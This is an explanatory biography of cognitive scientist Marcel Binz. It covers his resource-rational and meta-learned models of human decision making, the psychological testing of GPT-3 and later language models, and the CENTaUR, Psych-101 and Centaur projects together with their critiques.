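# Marcel Binz: research career and work with Eric Schulz

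## From machine learning to models of bounded decision makers

Marcel Binz is a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of how people learn and make decisions. Binz is best known for Psych-101, a dataset of over ten million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, and for Centaur, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) that Binz and a large team of collaborators trained further on those choices. Centaur, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, covers many kinds of task, while most models in psychology cover only one. Researchers disagree about whether such a system explains human behavior or only predicts it. By November 2026 Binz headed an independent research group called Core Cognition. The work began with the narrower question of why people, with limited brains, decide the way they do.

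### Cognitive models and how researchers fit them

A cognitive model is a theory of a mental process written as an algorithm or equation, so that it predicts what people will choose. The aim, writes Binz, in *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, an application for a European research grant, is to uncover processes that behavior alone does not reveal. Take the theory that a person choosing between two gambles compares their values, V(A) and V(B), but does so with some noise. As an equation it might read:

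P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (V(A) − V(B))))

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and s is the person's sensitivity to the difference. The person chooses at random when s = 0 and nearly always takes the better gamble when s is very large.

To fit the model, a researcher records a person's choices, tries different values of s and keeps the one that makes those choices most probable. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of minus the logarithm of the model's probability for each choice the person made. A choice with a model probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the score, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so lower is better. Researchers compare rival theories by these scores. They also penalize a model for its adjustable parameters, or test it on data not used for fitting, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any record of choices.

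Binz's early models rest on resource rationality, the idea that people decide as well as they can given limited computation, memory and time. A habit that looks like an error by an ideal standard may be the best policy for a mind with these limits. Such policies can be found with meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it acquires a way of learning new ones. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to guess the length of the next. To train a network to make such guesses, a researcher can show it a few lengths from one species, score its guess at the next one and adjust the strengths of its connections, then repeat this with other species.

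After training, the network's connection weights stay fixed, but its guesses about an unfamiliar species still improve with every measurement because each one changes the activity inside the network. Learning from examples in a model's input, without changing its weights, is called in-context learning. Large language models do something similar when a user puts a few worked examples into a prompt.

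### Tübingen, Stockholm, Marburg and Harvard

Binz trained in both fields that these models combine. Binz's CV lists a bachelor's degree in cognitive science from Tübingen (2015) and a master's in machine learning from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (2018), with a half-year internship at Facebook during that period. Binz then did a doctorate in psychology at Marburg under Dominik Endres. From September to December 2019, Binz visited the Harvard lab of Samuel Gershman, who studies learning and decision making with computational models, and met Eric Schulz there. Binz joined Schulz's group in Tübingen in early 2021.

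In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Human Learning* (2021), Binz argued that three principles account for much of human learning: people generalize to new situations, learn in ways adapted to their environment, and use short, simple algorithms. Binz granted that each principle is uncontroversial on its own. The thesis's contribution was to build algorithms that embody all three and test whether they behave like people. Binz and Endres had already tried the combination on a simple gambling task in *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019), and a fuller answer to that question became the longest study in the thesis.

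### Where shortcuts come from

A heuristic is a simple decision strategy that ignores part of the available information. Suppose option A beats option B by 2 on the most important attribute but loses by 1.5 on each of two others. Someone using one-reason decision making considers only the most important attribute and picks A. Someone using equal weighting adds up the differences, 2 − 3 = −1, and picks B. If someone instead weights every attribute by its importance, the choice depends on the weights. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.5 and favor A, while weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.8 give −0.4 and favor B.

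Psychologists had long proposed that people carry a toolbox of such shortcuts, but they had said less about where the tools come from or how a person picks one. Critics objected that the theory could not be falsified unless it predicted which heuristic people would use. The evidence was also mixed, since people relied on a single reason mostly when looking up information took time, money or memory, and seldom when it did not. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues proposed one model to explain both the origin of heuristics and the choice among them.

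The model treats each decision as a weighing problem. Let x be the list of differences between A and B, one per attribute, and w the list of weights that the attributes deserve. Random noise of size σ also affects how good each option turns out to be. The probability that A is the better option is then:

P(A is better) = Φ(w·x / (√2 σ))

The term w·x is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns that sum into a probability, and a sum of zero gives 50%. The decision maker has to infer w from feedback on earlier choices.

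An ideal observer would make this inference with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to do it instead, that is, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. After each trial the network receives the attribute differences and the correct answer, updates its state, and puts out an estimate of w together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Those two outputs and the next pair of options yield a new probability. Training on many simulated tasks adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

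E[ Σ −log p(cₜ₊₁ | xₜ₊₁, λₜ, Θ) ] + β · KL[ q(Θ; Λ) ‖ p(Θ) ]

The term before the plus sign is prediction error. It is the same negative log-likelihood as before, except that it scores predictions of the correct answer instead of a person's choice. Here cₜ₊₁ is the correct answer on the next trial, xₜ₊₁ is the set of attribute differences on that trial, λₜ is the network's current estimate of the weights and its uncertainty, and Θ is the strengths of the network's own connections. The sum runs over the trials of a task, and E averages over tasks and possible values of Θ.

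The rest of the formula penalizes complexity. The method gives each connection strength a probability distribution, q, with settings Λ, rather than an exact value. The researchers choose a default distribution, p(Θ), beforehand. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the default. Because of a result from information theory, it can also be interpreted as a description length, the amount of information needed to store the network. β sets how heavily that information is penalized. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and the network comes close to an ideal observer. As β rises, a connection remains only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

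This arrangement also answers an old objection to theories of optimal shortcuts, that finding the best shortcut can take as much effort as solving the problem in full. Here the laborious search happens during meta-learning, long before the decision, and the trained network runs quickly. Binz and colleagues leave open whether the search in humans would happen through evolution, individual experience or both.

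The team trained networks on tasks with four attributes and ten trials each, in three kinds of environment. Where the attributes were ranked by importance, the limited network put nearly all its weight on the first one, which is one-reason decision making. Where the ranking was unknown but the direction was known, because a higher value on any attribute favored an option, it gave the attributes nearly equal weights. Where neither was known, it gave them different weights, which matched no familiar heuristic. In the example above, a person who knows the ranking should therefore pick A, and one who knows only the directions should pick B. Without the complexity penalty, the networks tended towards the heuristics in the first trials of a task and then weighed the attributes more fully.

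Three experiments with students in Marburg tested these predictions. Participants saw pairs of aliens described by abstract numbers and guessed which alien would win a sports competition, with feedback after every guess. Each person completed 30 tasks of ten trials, and the importance of the attributes changed from task to task.

| What participants knew | Participants | Correct choices | Best description of individuals |
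|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of attributes | 28 | 68% | One-reason choice, for 23 |
| Direction of attributes | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting, for all 24 |
| Neither | 27 | 72% | Bounded meta-learned inference, for 22 |

In the first two studies, the network's predictions nearly coincide with those of the heuristic, so Binz and colleagues left the network out of the person-by-person comparison and tested it on the pooled data, where it beat the heuristics. When the rankings were known, it could also describe the people who used more than one attribute, by assigning them a lower β. When the directions were known, it captured the first choice of each task, where people already did well before any feedback. The third study used only two attributes, because many participants in a four-attribute version had performed near chance. In all three studies, people whose choices fitted a higher β also tended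 to respond faster, as one would expect if β is related to how simply a person decides.

The second study is the most striking, since all participants fell into the predicted group even though the information was free. The heuristics outperformed the ideal observer, but this comparison was weak because the ideal observer kept its original assumptions and did not use the hint about ranking or direction. The evidence also comes from 79 students at one university. The researchers drew the students' tasks from the same generator they had used to train the networks, except that they reduced the number of attributes to two. Binz and colleagues themselves raise the question of how closely that generator resembles everyday decisions.

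### Exploration on a budget

In the alien task, people learn the right answer after every guess. In many other decisions, they learn only about the option they tried, so they must choose between using what they know and finding out more. Binz and Schulz applied the same approach to this dilemma in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their main task was the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs.

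The network now learns to collect as much reward as it can within a fixed budget:

maximize E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to KL[ q(W | Λ) ‖ p(W) ] ≤ C

Here rₜ is the reward on pull t, W is the network's connection strengths, and C is the largest description length allowed. This model caps complexity, whereas the heuristics model penalized it. Binz and Schulz trained networks with caps from 1 to 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and examined how each network explored.

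They compared the networks with three known strategies. In Boltzmann exploration, the player usually takes the machine with the higher estimated payoff but sometimes picks the other at random. An upper-confidence-bound strategy adds a bonus for the machine the player knows less about. In Thompson sampling, the player draws a plausible payoff for each machine from current beliefs and takes the machine with the higher draw, so choices are more random when uncertainty is high. Below 100 nats, the networks behaved like a noisy Boltzmann player. From 100 nats upwards, their choices increasingly resembled Thompson sampling, and from about 1,000 they also showed a small bonus for uncertainty. This order makes sense because a player needs only average rewards for the first strategy but must also keep track of uncertainty for the other two.

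Binz and Schulz tested the models on human data from an experiment by Gershman, in which 44 people each played 20 bandit problems of ten pulls. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The limited network scored 5,563, while the best rival, Gershman's mixture of the three strategies, scored 6,159. The network best described 32 of the 44 players.

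Binz and Schulz then asked whether changing the budget mimics real differences between brains. One comparison used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which risky options pay 100 points each time but carry penalties averaging 125, while safe options pay 50 with penalties averaging 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the safe options, but patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, keep choosing the risky ones. Networks with a small enough budget also kept choosing the risky options. Binz and Schulz explain that the steady gain is easier to learn than the irregular loss, so a very limited learner attends to the gain.

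The other comparison used data from 147 people aged 12 to 28. Over adolescence, people become more likely to seek out the lesser-known option when they have many choices left to profit from what they learn, but their strategic use of random exploration does not change. Raising the network's budget reproduced both findings, though the growth in this directed exploration was only about half as large as in the human data, and retraining with noisier rewards did not close the gap. The two comparisons are weaker evidence than the fit to the bandit data. Changing the budget produces the right pattern of behavior, but nobody measured the description length of a patient's or a teenager's learning algorithm, and some other limit, such as short-term memory, might produce the same pattern.

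### The case for learned models over hand-built ones

By this point Binz had used one method on two different problems. The 2024 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, published online in November 2023, turned the method into a research program and compared it with the established alternative, Bayesian models of cognition. In those models, a researcher specifies what people believe before seeing any data (the prior) and how the data arise (the likelihood), then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the updated beliefs.

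The insect example shows how the two approaches connect. Suppose that lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that species averages center on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The three measured insects average 14.3 cm. Bayes' rule pulls the guess for the fourth slightly towards 10, to about 13.8 cm. A theorem from 1975 shows that no other way of predicting achieves a better log-likelihood than the Bayesian one, averaged over all the species one might meet. Training a network to maximize that log-likelihood on sampled species therefore pushes it towards the Bayesian answer, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Binz and colleagues argue that a meta-learned model can therefore capture any behavior that a Bayesian model can.

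That alone would be no reason to switch, and they accept that the burden of proof lies with the newcomer. They offer four reasons:

- Exact Bayesian calculations quickly become unmanageable, while a trained network answers in a single pass. Other approximations to Bayes share this advantage.
- A researcher often cannot write down the right prior or likelihood. One earlier model of how people learn functions assumed that 98.8% of functions are linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% of other nonlinear kinds. Those numbers worked, but nobody knows how often such functions occur in the world. Meta-learning needs only example tasks.
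- The researcher can limit a network's size or description length directly, as in the studies of heuristics and exploration.
- The researcher can build findings about the brain into the network's structure.

The second reason is the most important, because it applies to problems where a Bayesian model cannot be used at all. The difficulty then becomes collecting example tasks that resemble those people meet in life. Binz and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks: a trained network offers no formula to inspect, changing an assumption means training again from scratch, and training is not guaranteed to find the optimal solution. They present meta-learning as a complement to Bayesian models, and mainly as a tool for building optimal learners to compare with people, not as an account of how people acquire their ways of learning. In the longer term, they hoped for a single model that could handle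 many kinds of task, trained on a wide collection of experiments and able to follow instructions in ordinary language.

The journal published the article with commentaries from other researchers. Tim Vriens and colleagues objected that networks with huge numbers of free parameters are hard to interpret and hard to prove wrong, which limits their use in neuroscience. They preferred to fix an architecture based on known brain circuits and use meta-learning to tune only a few of its settings. Anna Székely and Gergő Orbán worried that assumptions that are explicit in a Bayesian model may stay hidden in a meta-learned one, and pointed out that newer Bayesian methods are also becoming more flexible.

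The criticism about falsifiability does not apply well to the heuristics study. Its model predicted a different strategy for each of three situations, and the participants could have behaved otherwise. The criticism is stronger regarding the brain, because the study predicted choices and response patterns but no neural activity that an experimenter could look for.

A learned model can get its human-like tendencies from the tasks it trains on, the structure of its network, or both, and Binz and co-authors titled their reply *Meta-learning: Data, architecture, and both* accordingly. The original article had left the balance to the researcher, who could build in almost no structure or a great deal. It had also counted tuning a few settings, the method Vriens and colleagues favor, as a form of meta-learning. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how much a scientist should fix in advance.

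## Work in Eric Schulz's group: testing and adapting language models

Binz published the exploration study and the article on meta-learned models while working with Eric Schulz. From February 2021 to November 2023, Binz was a postdoctoral researcher in Schulz's group, Computational Principles of Intelligence, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. In December 2023 both moved to the research center Helmholtz Munich, where Schulz became director of the Institute for Human-Centered AI and Binz became a research scientist and the institute's deputy head. Schulz studied psychology, statistics and computer science, wrote his doctoral thesis at University College London on how people generalize, and worked at Harvard with Gershman and Josh Tenenbaum before starting the Tübingen group in 2019. According to his Helmholtz Munich staff profile, *Dr. Eric Schulz*, his field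 is machine psychology, the use of psychological experiments and models to study how AI systems behave.

In psychology and machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Binz is first author and Schulz last on the exploration paper, the meta-learning article, both language-model papers described below and the 2025 *Nature* paper on Centaur. Binz's 2024 CV lists ten peer-reviewed publications, all co-authored with Schulz. They also supervised doctoral students together and shared the senior role on some of the students' papers. In the European grant application, Binz marks joint senior authorship on two papers from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML. Akshay Jagadish led one, on how people learn categories, and Johannes Schubert led the other, on learners that react differently to good and bad surprises. Author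 order is weak evidence of who had which idea, so it cannot settle how much each contributed to the program.

### GPT-3 as a participant

Binz and Schulz (2022) treated GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion adjustable parameters, as a participant in psychology experiments. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, but it could learn in context, as the networks in Binz's early work could. The journal *PNAS* published the study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, in 2023.

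Twelve of the tests were vignettes, short stories that end in a question. In the Linda problem, readers learn that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People often choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. In Wason's card task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly answered that A and 7 should be turned over, while most people choose A and 4. It answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make.

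Binz and Schulz did not take this as evidence that GPT-3 reasons like a person. The vignettes are famous, so its training text may well have contained them, and small changes led it to wrong answers. When they listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. In another problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

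They therefore turned to four experiments in which a program writes out each trial as text and adds the model's choices and their results as the game goes on. One consisted of more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only the largest of four GPT-3 models did better than chance, and it still did worse than people. It also showed three of six known human biases, such as preferring a guaranteed outcome to a risky one with a slightly higher average payoff.

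The horizon task tests how people search for information. Like the exploration study, it uses two slot machines, but the experimenter dictates the first four pulls, split either evenly between the machines or three to one. The player then makes either one or six free choices. With six free choices ahead instead of one, people choose more randomly and more often try the machine they have seen less of, a strategy called directed exploration.

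GPT-3 did neither, yet it outscored people. Its average regret, the gap between the expected payoff of the best option and that of the chosen one, was 2.72 points, against 3.24 for people. It started the long games better than people but improved less over the course of a game. In games this short, a player can do well by sticking with whichever machine looks better. GPT-3 also tended to choose the machine that appeared more often in the prompt. Binz and Schulz suspect this comes partly from its training, since a phrase that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again.

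They studied deliberation with a game involving two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time, and on arrival the player trades with aliens for treasure or junk. Suppose ship X lands on planet Y by chance and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take ship X again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch to ship Y, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists call these strategies model-free and model-based learning, and people mix them. In 200 simulated games, GPT-3's choices followed the model-based pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the quick, wrong answers it gave to all three trick questions among the vignettes.

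GPT-3 failed at the causal task. The prompt described 20 wine casks, listed which of the substances A, B and C each contained, and stated which substances cause which. GPT-3 had to predict how many of 20 new casks would contain C, either after someone found B in them or after someone added B by hand. If A causes both B and C, finding B makes C more likely because it suggests that A is present, but adding B does not. If B causes A and A causes C, B makes C more likely in either case. People adjust their predictions to the causes they are told about, but GPT-3 made the same predictions for both causal structures, so its correct answers were probably accidental.

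Binz and Schulz attributed GPT-3's lack of directed exploration and its failure at causal reasoning to the way it learned, by passively receiving text, whereas people also ask questions and act on the world. They recommended letting future models interact with their surroundings. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, because it included no model that had learned by acting. Binz and Schulz also warned that GPT-3's good scores might reflect how easy some classic tasks are more than GPT-3's ability.

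In the grant application, Binz calls this a "seminal study" that launched a new subfield. The paper's claims were more modest, and it acknowledged that other researchers were already applying methods from cognitive psychology to language models. Binz and Schulz later contributed to *Machine Psychology* (2023), a review of the approach by Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues. A version of the review appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

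### Later tests of language models

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and its scores are of historical interest. The group soon widened the comparison to 35 language models. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested them on seven experiments and derived ten measures of behavior from those experiments. Most of the well-known models scored higher than people on the horizon task, again without exploring as people do.

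Later evidence supports the worry about famous problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models solved well-known probability puzzles almost perfectly, but their scores fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles.

One disguised puzzle reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors, the player picks a door, and the host opens another that doesn't hide the car. The player should then switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the player wants one particular sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep, and it is the one the player doesn't want. This was certain to happen if the player's door hides the wanted sheep, but had only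 a 50% chance if it hides the car. Staying therefore wins two times in three, but several models advised switching. Some stronger models recognized the original puzzles behind the disguises, so the size of the drop only roughly measures how much the models rely on familiar wording.

Some later language models do explore, unlike GPT-3. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game with two slot machines and stable payoffs, these models reached human levels of directed exploration. With four machines whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, the models explored less effectively than people.

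Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well players gather evidence separately from how well they use it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before naming the biased one. People and the best models succeeded in about 61% of games, while a perfect player would succeed in 67.8%. Several reasoning models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, significantly so in all but one case. The weakness that Binz and Schulz found was therefore narrower in these tests, but still present.

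Newer models have improved more clearly at causal judgment. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. When the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. People adjust too little for this, and most of the models adjusted more. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when the problem gave no information about the effect, which people often fail to do. The models followed the stated rules more strictly than people, who seem to allow for unmentioned causes. The study did not repeat the test that GPT-3 failed, because its task did not contrast finding a substance with adding it.

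A model can thus get better at a task without becoming more like a person. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Schulz co-authored, compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments, mostly on commonsense reasoning. It measured fit by R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model reached 0.59 on text experiments, while the reliability of the human answers was 0.93. Larger and newer models fitted people better, but fit improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding.

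### From research subject to model of people

Binz and Schulz had already tried to close this gap in *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), a paper for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR, by training a language model on human choices. While the GPT-3 study had examined a language model, this paper used one to predict people's behavior. In *Max Planck Research Group Leader*, a job application, Binz presents this as a two-way exchange in which cognitive science helps researchers understand language models and language models inform theories of the mind.

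They started from LLaMA, a model from Meta whose internal workings are open to researchers, and used the version with 65 billion parameters. For each human choice they wrote a prompt with everything the person knew at that point and passed it through LLaMA. They then discarded LLaMA's own answer and kept the activity of its final layer, a long list of numbers known as an embedding. A simple formula turns that list into the probability that the person chooses option A:

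P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Here h is the embedding, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The formula has the same shape as the earlier one for noisy choices between gambles, but a weighted sum of LLaMA's activity replaces the difference in value. Binz and Schulz fitted w to people's choices, with a penalty on large weights. They called the result CENTaUR, after the mythical creature that is half human. It is a different model from the later Centaur. They describe the method as fine-tuning, although they trained only the added weights and left LLaMA's own connections fixed.

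The main data came from the two kinds of task that GPT-3 had been tested on. One dataset, choices13k, contains over a million choices that 14,711 people made between described gambles. The other contains 67,200 choices that 60 people made in the horizon task. Binz and Schulz split each dataset into 100 parts and predicted each part with weights fitted to the other 99.

They compared CENTaUR with a domain-specific model for each task. For gambles they used BEAST, which combines the average payoff of each gamble with a few mentally simulated outcomes. For the horizon task they used Gershman's mixture of exploration strategies, the hybrid model. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

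| Task | LLaMA alone | Domain-specific model | CENTaUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described gambles | 96,248.5 | 49,448.1 (BEAST) | 48,002.3 |
| Horizon task | 46,211.4 | 29,042.5 (hybrid) | 25,968.6 |

LLaMA alone performed close to chance. CENTaUR beat BEAST by about 3% and the hybrid model by about 11%. Averaged over the 67,200 choices in the horizon task, CENTaUR's score means it typically gave a 68% probability to the option the person chose, compared with 65% for the hybrid model. The gain is real but modest, and the hybrid model needs only a few parameters.

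Binz and Schulz also let CENTaUR make its own choices, because a model can predict single choices well and still behave oddly when it plays by itself. In the horizon task, its average regret was 2.38, close to people's 2.33 and far from LLaMA's 7.21. Like people, it chose more randomly and tried the lesser-known machine more often when it had more choices to come. LLaMA on its own showed neither effect. LLaMA's activity therefore contained the information needed to imitate human exploration, even though LLaMA did not use it to explore.

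CENTaUR best described 52 of the 60 people in the horizon task when each model had a single set of parameters for everyone. When Binz and Schulz let both CENTaUR and the hybrid model vary from person to person, CENTaUR's lead shrank from about 3,070 points to under 240. It scored 23,929.5 and the hybrid model 24,166.0, where lower is better.

They also tested CENTaUR on a task it had not seen. They fitted one set of weights to the gambles and the horizon task together, then predicted choices from an experiment by Basile Garcia and colleagues, in which people chose between an option whose odds they had read and one whose outcomes they had experienced. People relied mostly on the odds they had read and gave too little weight to the experienced option. CENTaUR did the same, whereas LLaMA alone weighed both options equally. CENTaUR scored 4,521.1, against 5,977.7 for random guessing and 6,307.9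 for LLaMA.

This is better evidence of generality than a good fit to familiar tasks, but the new task was similar to the training tasks. It combined described odds with experienced outcomes, and CENTaUR had trained on each separately. Binz and Schulz reported no comparison with a domain-specific model, so the scores show that training on human choices helped, but not that CENTaUR outperformed the best available theory of this task.

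Binz and Schulz cautioned that CENTaUR had so far shown only that LLaMA's embeddings are rich enough to account for human decisions. CENTaUR's weights are harder to interpret than the terms of the hybrid model, one of which adds a bonus for uncertainty. To interpret the model, they suggested tracing which parts of a prompt activate particular neurons. They also wanted to train on many more experiments, hoping that one model could eventually predict behavior in any new task. Binz took up that plan with Psych-101 and Centaur.

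## Psych-101, Centaur and the dispute over what it explains

CENTaUR was trained on data from only two kinds of task. For its successor, Binz set out to collect choices from across experimental psychology. The aim of a unified account goes back to Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, who argued in 1990 that only unified theories of cognition could bring order to the field's growing number of findings. Prospect theory, for example, is influential but describes how people choose between gambles, not how they learn, plan or explore.

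In the grant application, Binz calls himself "project initiator and lead coordinator" of a collaboration of over 40 researchers from Princeton, New York University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The published contribution list also names him as project lead. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) first described the model in a preprint, *Centaur*, as a foundation model of human cognition. The final version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2025. It presents Centaur as a single model that can predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words.

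### Turning experiments into text

Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The team looked for experiments with public data on every trial that text could describe without much loss, and transcribed them by hand. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. An invented example might read:

```
You can fish in one of two ponds, J or R. Each cast
earns 0 to 10 points. Earn as many points as you can.
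You press <<J>> and get 3 points.
You press <<R>> and get 7 points.
You press <<R>> and get 6 points.
```

Double angle brackets mark the participant's choices. Because every experiment uses this format, one model can process a memory test, a gambling task and a game about spaceships.

The text format also leaves out parts of the original experiments. In one experiment, people saw colors on a screen and had to quickly press a button for one color and do nothing for the other. Centaur receives only the words for the two colors. Orr, Cranford and colleagues point out in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that nobody has given people the text versions, so it is unknown whether people would behave the same way with them as in the original experiments. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the format excludes experiments that cannot be expressed in words. They add that the dataset leans towards learning and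 decision making, and towards participants from rich Western countries.

### Training only on the choices

The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it with a method called QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation). This method stores the original weights at reduced precision, leaves them fixed and adds a small trainable adapter alongside them:

Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂

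X is the activity entering a layer, W is the layer's fixed weights and Y is the layer's output. L₁ and L₂ are the adapter's new weights, and α scales their effect. L₁ compresses the input to eight numbers, and L₂ expands those to the size of the output. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W holds about 67 million weights and the adapter about 131,000. Across the whole model, the added weights equal 0.15% of the original number. The adapters change the processing inside every layer, unlike the earlier CENTaUR, which only read out LLaMA's final activity.

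During training the model reads the full transcript, including the instructions and points, but only its predictions of the human choices count towards the loss, the error that training reduces. If it gives the three choices in the fishing example probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.51 + 0.11 = 1.31. Training took one pass through the data, which lasted about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, where the model learned peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new data.

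### Predicting new people and new tasks

For the main test, the team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the other 10%. Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods per response, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Domain-specific models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
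| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.51 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.60 to the choice the person made, because exp(−0.51) ≈ 0.60. Llama's score of 0.63 corresponds to a probability of about 0.53, and guessing between two options gives 0.50. Centaur clearly predicts better than Llama, but individual choices remain hard to predict.

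Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than the domain-specific models did in all but one of the experiments for which the team had built such a model. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning or following instructions did no better than plain Llama, so Centaur's gain came from the human data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The comparison favors Centaur in one respect, because each domain-specific model had a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in the transcript. Binz and colleagues checked how much this matters in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later payments. When they removed the earlier choices from the prompt, Centaur only matched the domain-specific models. So in these tasks its lead came from tracking the individual or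 the sequence of choices, not from a better account of how people weigh the options.

The new cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships in the two-step task, a game that Binz and Schulz had earlier given GPT-3. The new structure was Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to the horizon task. Here the domain-specific model used parameters fitted to the two-option version, so its poor score of 0.98 is weak evidence of how well a model made for three options would do. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. Centaur again beat Llama, but it typically gave people's answers a probability of only 0.19. It was also significantly better than Llama in five of six further experiments, which covered subjects such as moral decisions and economic games.

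In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues at Saarland University tested Centaur on a task much further from its training. They used nine published studies in which programmers read code and, for instance, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur scored 1.63 overall and Llama 1.85. Centaur was significantly better than Llama in seven studies and slightly worse in one, which concerned small code patterns known to mislead readers.

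Lehmen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompts. Removing a participant's earlier answers reduced Llama's performance more, while removing the code or the task description reduced Centaur's more. This suggests that Centaur made better use of the task itself. But its lead also grew sharply when the prompt contained no useful information, probably because Psych-101 had trained it to give single-character answers. Part of the gain therefore comes from familiarity with how experiments record answers. The study supports the value of training on human choices, but it does not show that Centaur beats the best theory of the task, because it did not include a domain-specific model of code reading.

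### When Centaur makes its own choices

In all these tests, Centaur is given what a person has done so far and predicts the next step. In a stricter test, which Binz and Schulz had also given CENTaUR, the model plays alone and its own choices are fed back into the transcript. The difference matters in a game with two slot machines, where one pays out more often at first and the other more often later. Someone who plays well may switch only once, so a model that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on nearly every trial, but it may never switch when it plays alone.

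When Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and showed a similar level of directed exploration. In the two-step task, some simulated players planned ahead, others repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two, much as in the human data.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a less favorable result with three tasks:

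- **Reversal learning.** One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less to the swap when it played alone. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end.
- **The horizon task.** Centaur predicted people about as well as a domain-specific model. Its own choices did not change with the length of the game as people's do, and did not improve in the same way over the long games.
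- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.** Players must discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. This test was not in Psych-101. Centaur predicted people less well than a domain-specific model, and when playing it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

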